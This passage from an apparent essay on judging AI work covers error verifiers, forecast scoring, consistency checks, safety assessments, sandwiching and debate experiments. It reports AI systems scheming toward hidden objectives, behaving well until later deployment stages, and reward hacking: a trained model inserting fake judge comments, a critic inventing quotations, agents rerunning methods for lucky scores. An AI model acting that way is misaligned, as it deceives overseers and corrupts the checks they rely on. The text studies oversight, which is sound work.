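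Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers have a serious error and a verifier flags 198 of them. If it also flags 10 percent of the sound papers, experts have to look at 278 papers, and 71 percent of the flags are right. If it flags half of the sound papers, they have to look at 598, and only a third of the flags are right. Recall is 99 percent in both cases, but the second saves the experts less than half of their work. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found the verifier's confidence scores too unreliable for deciding when a person needs to look, so experts can't rely on those scores to choose which flags to skip. Recall also fell when a paper contained more than one error, which is surely common in bad papers.

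It is also unclear how well these results apply to errors that nobody has catalogued, because a benchmark built on a classification can include only the types already described. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that their classification is complete, and expect to revise it as doctors revise the classification of diseases. A verifier that caught 99 percent of the listed types would get the same score whether it caught all of the other types or none.

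There is a way to estimate how many errors remain, which ecologists use to count fish. If one verifier finds a errors, another finds b, and c of these are the same, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{c}$$

With 30, 20 and 15, the estimate is 40 errors. The verifiers have found 35 different ones, so about five remain. But the formula assumes that the verifiers miss errors independently. If no AI model detects a certain type of mistake, that type adds nothing to a, b or c, and the estimate leaves it out. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this weakness in human reviewers, and verifiers trained on similar data may well share it. A more convincing test would use errors that were discovered only after the classification and the verifiers were finished.

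### What the text leaves out

Even a verifier with perfect recall and precision could not settle most scientific claims by reading, though it could catch some that are impossible. The GRIM test, for example, checks whether a reported average is possible. If 20 people answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake. A program called statcheck checks significance tests by recalculating them from the other numbers in the paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that it found at least one inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers that its developers examined. These tests can reveal errors, but they can't show that a result is real, since an invented average of 3.45 would pass the GRIM test.

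A paper's conclusion can also be false by chance, even if the scientists made no mistakes. A significance test is an imperfect check, like those on a model's answers, and at the usual threshold it passes 5 percent of false ideas. If one idea in ten is true and experiments detect 80 percent of true effects, 36 percent of positive results are false. John Ioannidis popularized this argument in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005). A paper that is false by chance would read just like a true one, so reading it more carefully would not help.

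Readers can judge a finding partly by how plausible the idea was to begin with and how strong the evidence is. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research*, Dreber and colleagues (2015) had researchers bet on which psychology studies would replicate, and the market correctly predicted the results for 71 percent of 41 studies. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding which studies to repeat, but they don't replace the replications.

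Repeating a study properly often takes more resources than the original. An experiment needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. For d = 0.5, that is 64 people per group. If the true effect is half as large, as it was on average in the psychology replications, the number rises to 256. This is consistent with Kosoy's point that checking an answer never has to be harder than solving the problem, because the original scientists had not really solved it. They made a claim using 64 people per group, but they would also have needed 256 to answer the question reliably.

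Anyone repeating a study also has to know what the original scientists did. *Challenges for Assessing Replicability in Preclinical Cancer Biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from important cancer papers, of which the team completed 50. None of the papers described its experiments fully enough for the team to repeat them without asking the authors, and for about a third of the experiments the authors gave no useful help or did not reply.

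Missing details make a failed replication hard to interpret, because the original researchers can always say that the replicators did it wrong, and sometimes they will be right. Suppose a claim has an even chance of being true, and a faithful replication would succeed 90 percent of the time if it is true and 2.5 percent of the time if it is false. After a failure, the chance that the claim is true drops to 9 percent. Now suppose there is also a 30 percent chance that the replicators guess some missing detail wrongly and so miss a real effect. A failure then lowers the chance that the claim is true only to 28 percent.

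In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) describe a paper as a lossy compression of the research behind it. They trained an AI agent to fill in what is missing. The agent receives a paper with one figure blacked out and has an hour and a seventh of a GPU to run an experiment that recreates the figure. It usually can't repeat the original experiment at full size, so it has to decide what a faithful smaller version would be.

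Here Falck and colleagues had the original figure as the answer, but they could not score the agent just by comparing its figure with the original. An agent could draw the expected curve without running the experiment, and an honest small experiment might produce a somewhat different curve. Their AI judge therefore also reads the code and assesses whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent acted with integrity. To check whether the judge's scores could be trusted, they paid 20 researchers £150 a task to rank the attempts.

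## Strategic judgments: forecasts, policies and decisions to deploy an AI system

A scientist who doubts a finding can repeat the experiment, but a central bank that raised interest rates can't go back and leave them alone to learn what prices would have done. It may wait two years to see how prices respond, and if inflation falls, the cause could be the higher rates or cheaper oil.

Luck makes a single result even less informative. If good plans succeed 60 percent of the time and bad plans 40 percent, and a plan is equally likely to be good or bad, then one success raises the chance that it was good from 50 percent to only 60. Training an AI system to make better plans would take many results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), notes that one can eventually judge a business strategy by its profits, but this feedback is slow and scarce.

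In strategic games like chess, outcomes work well as a check. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, point out that people can easily tell whether a chess program won, even though they can't tell whether its individual moves were right. A beginner could compare two programs by letting them play 1,000 games and counting the wins. This works because the games are short, the players can start again from the same position, and the rules determine who won.

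In other settings, a decision can make it impossible to check the forecast behind it. Fluri and colleagues note that if a court jails a suspect because a model predicts another crime, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have committed it. Similarly, a company that cancels the release of an AI system because it expects an accident never learns whether the accident would have happened.

### Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one

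Forecasts are among the easiest strategic judgments to score, because the forecaster commits to a number in advance. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Suppose events of some kind happen 70 percent of the time, and one forecaster always says 70 percent while another always says 60.

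| | Event happens (70% of the time) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Says 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Advantage of saying 70% | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.01 |

The better forecaster has the worse score on three questions in ten, and loses nearly twice as much on each of those as they gain on each of the others. Their advantage takes two values that are 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.0917. Over n independent questions, the standard error of the average advantage is 0.0917/√n. For the expected advantage of 0.01 to equal two standard errors,

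$$0.01 = \frac{2 \times 0.0917}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx 336$$

More generally, if one forecaster gives the true probability p and the other is off by δ, the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

If the second forecaster said 65 percent, it would take 1,344 questions to tell them apart. These numbers are low, because with 336 questions the observed advantage would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. An 80 percent chance of reaching two standard errors takes about 680 questions. In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) make a similar calculation for a benchmark that compares AI agents with prediction market prices. They find that detecting an advantage of 0.02 with 80 percent reliability takes about 350 resolved questions, and detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many.

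A strategist who makes ten major forecasts a year would need about 34 years to answer 336 questions. The questions also have to be independent. If each group of ten depended on a single election, 336 questions would provide only about as much evidence as 34 independent ones.

Other kinds of question have plenty of known outcomes. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) draws 3,000 questions from more than 600,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, a prediction market. With 3,000 independent questions, the better forecaster's advantage would be about six standard errors. But such a collection can include only questions with known outcomes, so it can't show how well anyone forecasts the world in 2040. Trusting a model's long-range forecasts because of its short-range record also relies on easy-to-hard generalization, which nobody can test in this case until the long-range outcomes are known.

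Choosing the best of many forecasters is harder than comparing two. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the most accurate one never won. The best forecasters gave nearly identical answers and so got similar scores, while some of the less accurate ones happened to err in the direction of what occurred. The effect is weaker when no contestant is close to perfect, and Aldous acknowledges that real forecasters' errors are less independent than he assumed. Even so, a company that tried hundreds of AI advisers on 100 questions and kept the one with the best score might well be choosing one that scored best by luck.

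An experimenter who could see the true probability of an event would need far fewer questions to tell which forecast is better. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that real forecasting data record only what happened, never the true probability. The study therefore also uses simulated data in which the true probability is available. There, a single question is enough to show that 70 percent is a better answer than 60, much as a factoring answer can be checked against a factor planted in advance.

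### Contradictions that need no outcome

An overseer can sometimes find a mistake in a forecast before the outcome is known. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, although the overseer can't tell which. Fluri and colleagues call this a consistency check.

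They used the idea to find mistakes in Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any person. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game. But in about 1,200 of 200,000 such positions, doing so changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Counting the program's wins would not have shown where these mistakes were.

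A natural way to measure a contradiction between forecasts is by how much money someone could make from it. Suppose a model gives each of two parties a 60 percent chance of winning an election that only one of them can win. If the model had to bet at its own odds, someone could sell it a 60-cent ticket on each party that pays a dollar if that party wins. The seller would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this principle and applied them to the leading models of the time. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the simplest check, that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, in more than half of cases.

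Newer models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most of them correctly handle markets in which one outcome excludes or includes another. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, still found many contradictions when they asked 15 models about the next day's stock returns, one question at a time. One model gave probabilities of 40 and 38 percent to two ranges that don't overlap, but 82 percent to the two together. Adding irrelevant details to the questions could make the contradictions ten times larger.

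Their results also suggest that consistency can be a useful early sign of accuracy. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Consistency clearly distinguished the models in 101 of the 105 possible pairs, while Brier scores did so in only 32.

But a consistent forecast can still be wrong. Of the two forecasters in the table, one would put the chance that the event doesn't happen at 30 percent and the other at 40, so both are consistent, and a consistency check can't rank the first above the second. Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. Paleka and colleagues note that a model could pass several of their checks by answering 50 percent to everything. So although a consistency check never rejects a forecaster who gives the true probabilities, its false-accept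 rate can be very high.

Training a model to pass such checks might make them less informative. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asks a model several related questions and adjusts the answers until they are consistent. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks it used, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. The election example suggests why. Changing 60 and 60 percent to 50 and 50, 60 and 40, or 40 and 60 would remove the contradiction, but arithmetic alone can't determine which pair is right. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports improving both consistency and accuracy by having the system examine the reasoning behind each forecast before reconciling them. The system can therefore use contradictions to find forecasts to re-examine, but any gain in accuracy has to come from what it finds when it does.

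Policy decisions depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely unemployment is to rise if a law passes. If a model gives the law a 50 percent chance of passing, and gives unemployment a 40 percent chance of rising if the law passes, then to be consistent it must give a 20 percent chance that both happen. Of the ten checks, this consistency check had some of the strongest correlations with accuracy, 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on another. Some of that correlation probably arises because better models do better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

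If the law doesn't pass, the conditional forecast can never be checked against an outcome. Even if the law passes and the forecast proves accurate, the government may not learn whether the law was a good idea. Legislators might pass it because they already expect unemployment to rise, in which case the law's passage and rising unemployment would go together even if the law had no effect.

### Assessing whether an AI system is safe

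A company about to deploy a new AI system needs a forecast of what the system will do. Bowkis and colleagues call the most important forecast an overall safety assessment. It estimates the probability that the system isn't scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. To justify deployment, the estimate must show low risk and be calibrated, so that about 1 percent of the systems given a 1 percent chance of scheming are in fact scheming.

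Outcomes are almost useless for checking this calibration. By the formula above, distinguishing an assessor who correctly says 1 percent from one who says 2 percent would take about 1,600 independent deployments. A scheming system might also hide what it was doing, so a deployment with no known incidents wouldn't count as a clear outcome.

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to assess the next. They argue that even if the agents doing the research aren't scheming, the plan could produce a convincing assessment that a dangerous system is safe. Two parts of the work are fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

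Choosing what to measure is one of these strategic judgments. Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful system would do serious harm by giving it the chance, so they have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models deliberately made misaligned. Somebody then has to judge how well a good result on the substitute predicts the system's behavior in real use.

The other task is combining evidence that isn't independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest that a system isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20 percent beforehand, and each paper would be reassuring about a scheming system 30 percent of the time. If the papers are independent and would always be reassuring about an honest system, ten reassuring papers reduce the chance of scheming to about one in 700,000. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory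 of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in a way that makes every paper reassuring. The chance of scheming is then about one in 41. Each paper could be sound given its assumptions, and an eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would hardly change the result.

An assessor could avoid this problem by relying on only a few key papers. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent chose those papers, the assessor would be trusting the agent's judgment about which ones matter.

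Training may also leave behind mostly the errors that reviewers tend to miss. Suppose an AI agent's work contains 100 mistakes that reviewers each have a 90 percent chance of catching, and 20 that they each have a 10 percent chance of catching. If training removes mistakes in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, 10 of the first kind and 18 of the second remain. Reviewers would have caught 77 percent of the mistakes before training, but they catch only 39 percent of the remaining ones, even though they are just as skilled as before.

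In this example training still helps, because the number of mistakes that get past the reviewers falls from 28 to about 17. But if the agent also produces ten times as much research, about 170 get through. Bowkis and colleagues expect the volume of research to grow and reviewers under time pressure to miss more of the mistakes. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a human researcher would make. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the experiment's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer could easily fix this but might never think to check for it.

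Science has recovered from many errors of judgment. Most 19th-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the ether, until later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in a safety assessment may not be corrected in time, because a company could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds them. Releasing a system in stages would presumably reveal some faults, such as a tendency to flatter users. It would be less useful against scheming, because a scheming system would have a reason to behave well until the later stages.

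In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth argues that if people's survival depends on even one property they can't verify, that property can block the whole plan of delegating alignment work, however many others they can verify. One of his examples is whether a system builds another AI. A more hopeful commenter suggests that developers could study the simple kinds of deception they can detect and use what they learn to find subtler ones. Another replies that everything may look fine until it suddenly fails, as when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX seemed an excellent investment until it collapsed. Studying detectable deception surely improves the odds, but nobody can count the kinds that have escaped detection, so the size of the improvement is hard to estimate.

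### Three kinds of research

Carlsmith is more optimistic about a large part of this work. He divides research into three domains by how people evaluate it. In the first, researchers try to raise a number, such as a model's score on a benchmark. The second is normal science, in which people ask whether an experiment was well designed and whether a hypothesis fits the data. He includes mathematics in this domain because its methods of evaluation are so strong. The third is conceptual research, such as philosophy or thinking about the distant future, in which people can only think and argue about whether the work is right.

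Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. A question can also change domains over time. A prediction about 2040 will eventually have a definite answer, but today it belongs to the third domain because nobody can check the answer when they need to decide.

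He is optimistic about the first two domains because experiments and formal methods have helped scientists reach agreement and make steady progress. Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models, and he thinks these have advantages over experiments in biology. Researchers can inspect and change everything inside a model, and they can run tests at the speed of a computer. AI agents could therefore do much of this research under adequate supervision. Some of it would improve the methods for judging conceptual work, for example by testing which forms of AI assistance help people notice a bad argument.

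Carlsmith suggests that when people can't judge a piece of work directly, they also look at the process that produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and few people could invent such a story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence. If experiments showed that a model behaves honestly across many tasks that can be checked, people would have some reason to trust it on one that can't. This depends on the model behaving the same way when it knows that nobody can check, which is why Carlsmith considers it important to detect scheming.

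One reader of the essay objected that the three domains are a distraction and that the ease of verifying progress is what matters. In this reader's view, a few perceptive biologists may work out the truth from indirect hints, but they need direct evidence to convince everyone else. The reader argued that philosophers have no such evidence, so bad ideas survive, and people who hold them can advance in the field and hire others who agree. The reply was that it still helps to know why some work is easier to verify, and that experiments and formal methods are among the main reasons.

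The objection seems to make Carlsmith's third domain look even worse. An expert might spot a fatal flaw in a safety assessment and still have no way to convince the company's board.

The second domain also gives reason to be less optimistic. Science has a good record overall, but it built that record over decades, as later work corrected earlier mistakes. Individual findings are much less reliable when first published, as the replications in psychology showed. A company deciding whether to deploy an AI system needs to know which recent experiments are right before anyone has had time to build on them. Bowkis and colleagues add that even a routine test of a model involves judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what the model did.

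Carlsmith places part of the deployment decision in the third domain, conceptual work. He writes that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He thinks people may be able to do enough of this work themselves for the first AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mostly about how much conceptual work remains after the experiments and how badly people would do it.

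### Automated researchers with a number to raise

A 2026 Anthropic project shows how well AI agents can do in the first domain. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known failures of AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then invented ways to train each failure out of small models, with three to five benchmarks to measure their progress.

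The score for each benchmark was the percentage of the gap closed by the new method between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is low if any one score is low. A method that scored 81 percent on one benchmark and 1 percent on another would have an ordinary average of 41 percent but a geometric mean of 9 percent. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a weakness in a single benchmark.

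The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top methods also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, which suggests that the models' behaviour had really changed. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to unseen ones.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on every one. They don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scores, some of which were high partly by luck.

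Even though the goal was to raise a clearly defined score, the checks had gaps. To protect the model's general abilities, the team rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's score on any of three standard tests. But the tests were small, so a drop of about 10 points could pass. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten reported methods, and five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points.

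A monitoring system also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a higher score by chance, as the agents in Epoch's test did. Chen and colleagues caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour. The version that Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 percent. The experiment is close to the plan that worries Bowkis and colleagues, because a weaker system was helping to align a stronger one. However, Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the audit score, so the score is weaker evidence than a result on an unseen benchmark would be.

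The project supports Carlsmith's optimism about the first domain, but people had already done the conceptual work of deciding which ten failures to study and which benchmarks measured them. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that the agents would have no target for failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark. A company with a model that scores well on deception tests would still have to judge how well those scores predict the model's behaviour in use.

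### Problems that nobody has written down

In the discussion under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth claims that most real problems lie outside NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One of his examples is choosing the refrigerator that best fits his long-term values. He has no idea how to write a program that would recognize the right one. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he still couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

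One commenter agrees that Wentworth can't check the answer, but says that complexity theory has nothing to do with it, because NP is a class of formal problems and choosing a refrigerator isn't a formal problem. The commenter compares it with counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. That problem is probably outside NP, but it has a slow solution, which is to try every combination and count the ones that work, whereas nobody can describe even a slow method for finding Wentworth's best refrigerator. If he could write a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator, the problem would be easy, since a computer could score every model in the shop and pick the highest.

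The commenter seems right, and the distinction matters for oversight. A faster computer helps with a formal problem that is slow to solve, but it doesn't help someone who can't say what would count as a solution. In deciding whether to deploy an AI system, the difficulty is mostly in saying what would count as a solution. A company can make the problem formal by setting a rule, such as releasing any system that scores above 95 percent on a certain audit, but people would still have to judge whether the rule was the right one. Formalizing a theorem requires a similar judgment, but mathematicians can usually agree on what the theorem should say.

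Another participant in the discussion doubts that the refrigerator example matters, arguing that hidden faults count against buying a product only if the buyer could more easily make a better one, and hardly anyone could build a refrigerator. This is a fair defence of Leike's principle that evaluation is easier than generation. The argument is less reassuring about deployment, because a company that can't tell whether a system is safe can also choose not to release it.

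The commenter's distinction also explains why an experimenter can't build a known-answer ladder for deployment decisions. Nobody can write a program that generates questions they can't state formally, so the experimenter has to find real questions that somebody has already answered, as Bowkis and colleagues propose.

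## Trials in which judging is the hard part and the answer is still known

Experimenters who can't build a hard judgment problem by starting from its answer can still arrange to know more than the overseer. They can ask a specialist, plant a flaw, withhold a document, run a chess engine, or wait until somebody finishes the research.

### Sandwiching

A sandwiching experiment uses a model whose ability lies between a non-expert's and an expert's. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the non-expert as knowing what they want but supervising poorly, and the expert as able to evaluate the output reliably. The non-expert uses the technique being tested to supervise the model, and the experimenter measures how far the result falls short of what expert supervision would have achieved.

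The first such experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), used multiple-choice questions with known answers. Some were exam questions from the MMLU collection, and others were about long passages that participants had little time to read. Participants could consult an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

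In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to answer the exam questions correctly. Participants had seemed to be catching the assistant's mistakes, but some of the gain may have come from answering the questions they knew and believing the assistant on the rest.

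Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 percent of the questions, and the assistant is right 75 percent of the time, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the assistant's answers to the rest, they score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80 percent. That is 5 points better than the assistant alone, even though the person never evaluates anything it says. With an assistant that is right 95 percent of the time, the advantage shrinks to 1 point.

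Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with questions that few participants could answer unaided. They gave 192 people two-choice questions about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's own answer was right on 75 percent of the questions. Participants scored about 55 percent before talking to the model and 71 percent afterwards, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

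Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't improve their overall accuracy, though they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer this time, so the participants didn't need to detect an error.

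Newer studies also find that people add little to a strong model unless the help they get is well designed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human judgments with those of GPT-5-mini improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over the model alone. The model was wrong and the person right on only 8.9 percent of items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them could have gained no more than 8.9 points. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people checking facts in AI outputs. Showing them an AI system's verdict and explanation made them rely on it too much, while showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

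Sandwiching also works only up to expert level, as Leike observed. The experimenter can widen the gap between the non-expert and the model by choosing a less skilled non-expert, but can't make the expert more capable. As models improve, there will also be fewer tasks on which experts are still clearly better.

### Answers that somebody has made worse

Leike's preferred design doesn't need an expert to say whether an answer is right. The experimenter starts with a real question and answer, such as an answer ChatGPT gave a user. A person or an AI system then introduces a subtle flaw. The experimenter may not know whether the original was perfect, but does know that the new version is worse. Each reviewer sees one version, chosen at random, and has to find the flaw if there is one. Some reviewers work alone and others use the oversight technique being tested.

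Some reviewers must see the original answer, so that the trial also measures how often they reject sound work. Suppose that reviewers working alone reject 40 percent of the altered answers and 10 percent of the originals. With an AI assistant, they reject 70 percent of the altered answers and 40 percent of the originals. They catch many more flaws, but the difference between the two rates is still 30 points, so the assistant may only have made them more suspicious. The *BMJ*'s test of its reviewers couldn't have revealed such a change because every paper contained errors.

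Leike described an early use of altered answers in which people looked for flaws in summaries. Some summaries came from an AI system, some from people, and some from people who had deliberately included a subtle flaw. AI-written critiques helped participants find more flaws in all three kinds of summary. An audience member asked whether the results meant that planted flaws were easier to find than natural ones. Leike agreed that the comparison was unclear because people tend to plant flaws that aren't very hard to find.

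One way to make the test harder is to discard any flaw that a first group of reviewers finds. The trial can still compare two techniques on the remaining flaws, but it can't estimate how often reviewers miss flaws in ordinary work, because it includes only flaws that the first group missed.

Another audience member worried that reviewers might detect the alteration itself. An inserted sentence may differ slightly in style from the surrounding text, whether or not it is false. Leike said that an AI assistant could be especially good at recognizing text that another AI system has tampered with, and that this isn't the ability he wants to measure. An experimenter could check for this by making harmless changes to some answers, such as rewording a correct sentence so that it stays correct. If reviewers reject these answers almost as often as the flawed ones, they are noticing the editing.

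### Debates before a judge who knows less

Experimenters test debate on questions they know the answers to, using a judge less capable than the debaters. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

Many early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, but partly because the debaters could quote the relevant passage. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

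Judges can also lack knowledge or hold false beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9 percent, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3 percent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers recruited 507 people so that about half started with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. The AI judges in the table were not told to hold a particular belief.

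| Judges and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3 | 57.6 |
| People, consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters), debate | 72.3 | 47.5 |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant, but the judges started below chance and finished only somewhat above it. About 90 people judged under those conditions, and a group that size would quite often score 57.6 percent by guessing. The voting result is more encouraging. Discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing, so people seem to have done better by voting independently.

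Debate made the smallest AI judge much less accurate. The decline for Claude Sonnet 4 could be chance, but experimenters can't assume that a cheap AI judge will respond to debate as people do. The two larger AI judges in the table were still far more accurate than the people, probably because they could already answer many of the questions from memory.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results with AI judges. In the experiments, one model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a critic says whether it agrees with the solution and why. A weaker model then judges the solution without seeing the experimenters' tests or answer key. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic cut the judge's false-accept rate by 7.3 to 10 points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers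 as before. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Rounds of rebuttal after the first critique had no measurable effect. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate. An overseer can run those tests on code, but on a task with no known answers they would have to assume that the critic is still better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

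Style can also sway a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Devices such as jargon and extra length shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the side that used them. The study included only debates in which the device had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect may be smaller, but training a model to win debates would similarly select for devices that sway judges.

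### Training against the judge

Most of these experiments use debaters not trained to persuade the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added that training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using as its reward the approval of a weaker AI judge that stayed fixed during training. They had the true answers but used them only for measurement.

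Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It had learned to insert comments that seemed to come from someone else, such as the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, it did this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's assessments meanwhile shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the other version, the same model also learned to play a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic made up about 45 percent of the difference. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important than the higher peak that accuracy stayed near its peak, because someone without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

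The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think players trained through debate will hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. Without an answer key, developers would struggle to know whether their restrictions were enough. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, so the experiment covers only a moderate gap between judge and solver.

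### Bad advice in chess

In chess, experimenters can check answers with an engine that plays better than any human expert. A weak player receives advice from stronger players, some of whom secretly want the weak player to lose, and the engine can later evaluate every move. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes a version with AI systems in every role. It also suggests having the player choose a move before hearing the advice, so that the experimenter can tell whether the advice changed the player's choice.

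*Deception Chess* gave a player one honest adviser and two deceptive ones, all rated about 1,550. By the organizer's rough ratings, the player was at 850 and the computer opponent at 1,250, so the player would normally score about 9 percent against it. The player won, but afterwards thought one of the deceivers was 70 percent likely to be the honest adviser.

That deceiver had planned to earn the player's trust and betray it later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. At one point the honest adviser supported moving the queen to a central square. The deceiver, who also thought this was the best move, invented a worry that the queen might get trapped there. The player believed it and chose another move. The engine later showed that the worry was justified, so the deceiver had accidentally kept the player from making a serious mistake.

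In a second game, a near-beginner played with advisers rated about 1,900. He lost after capturing a rook on a deceiver's advice, although the honest adviser had called the move a horrible blunder. He said afterwards that he was sure this deceiver had been lying, but he had been short of time. The result of a game is a poor measure of how well someone judges advice, since the first player won while trusting the wrong adviser and the second lost while distrusting the deceiver.

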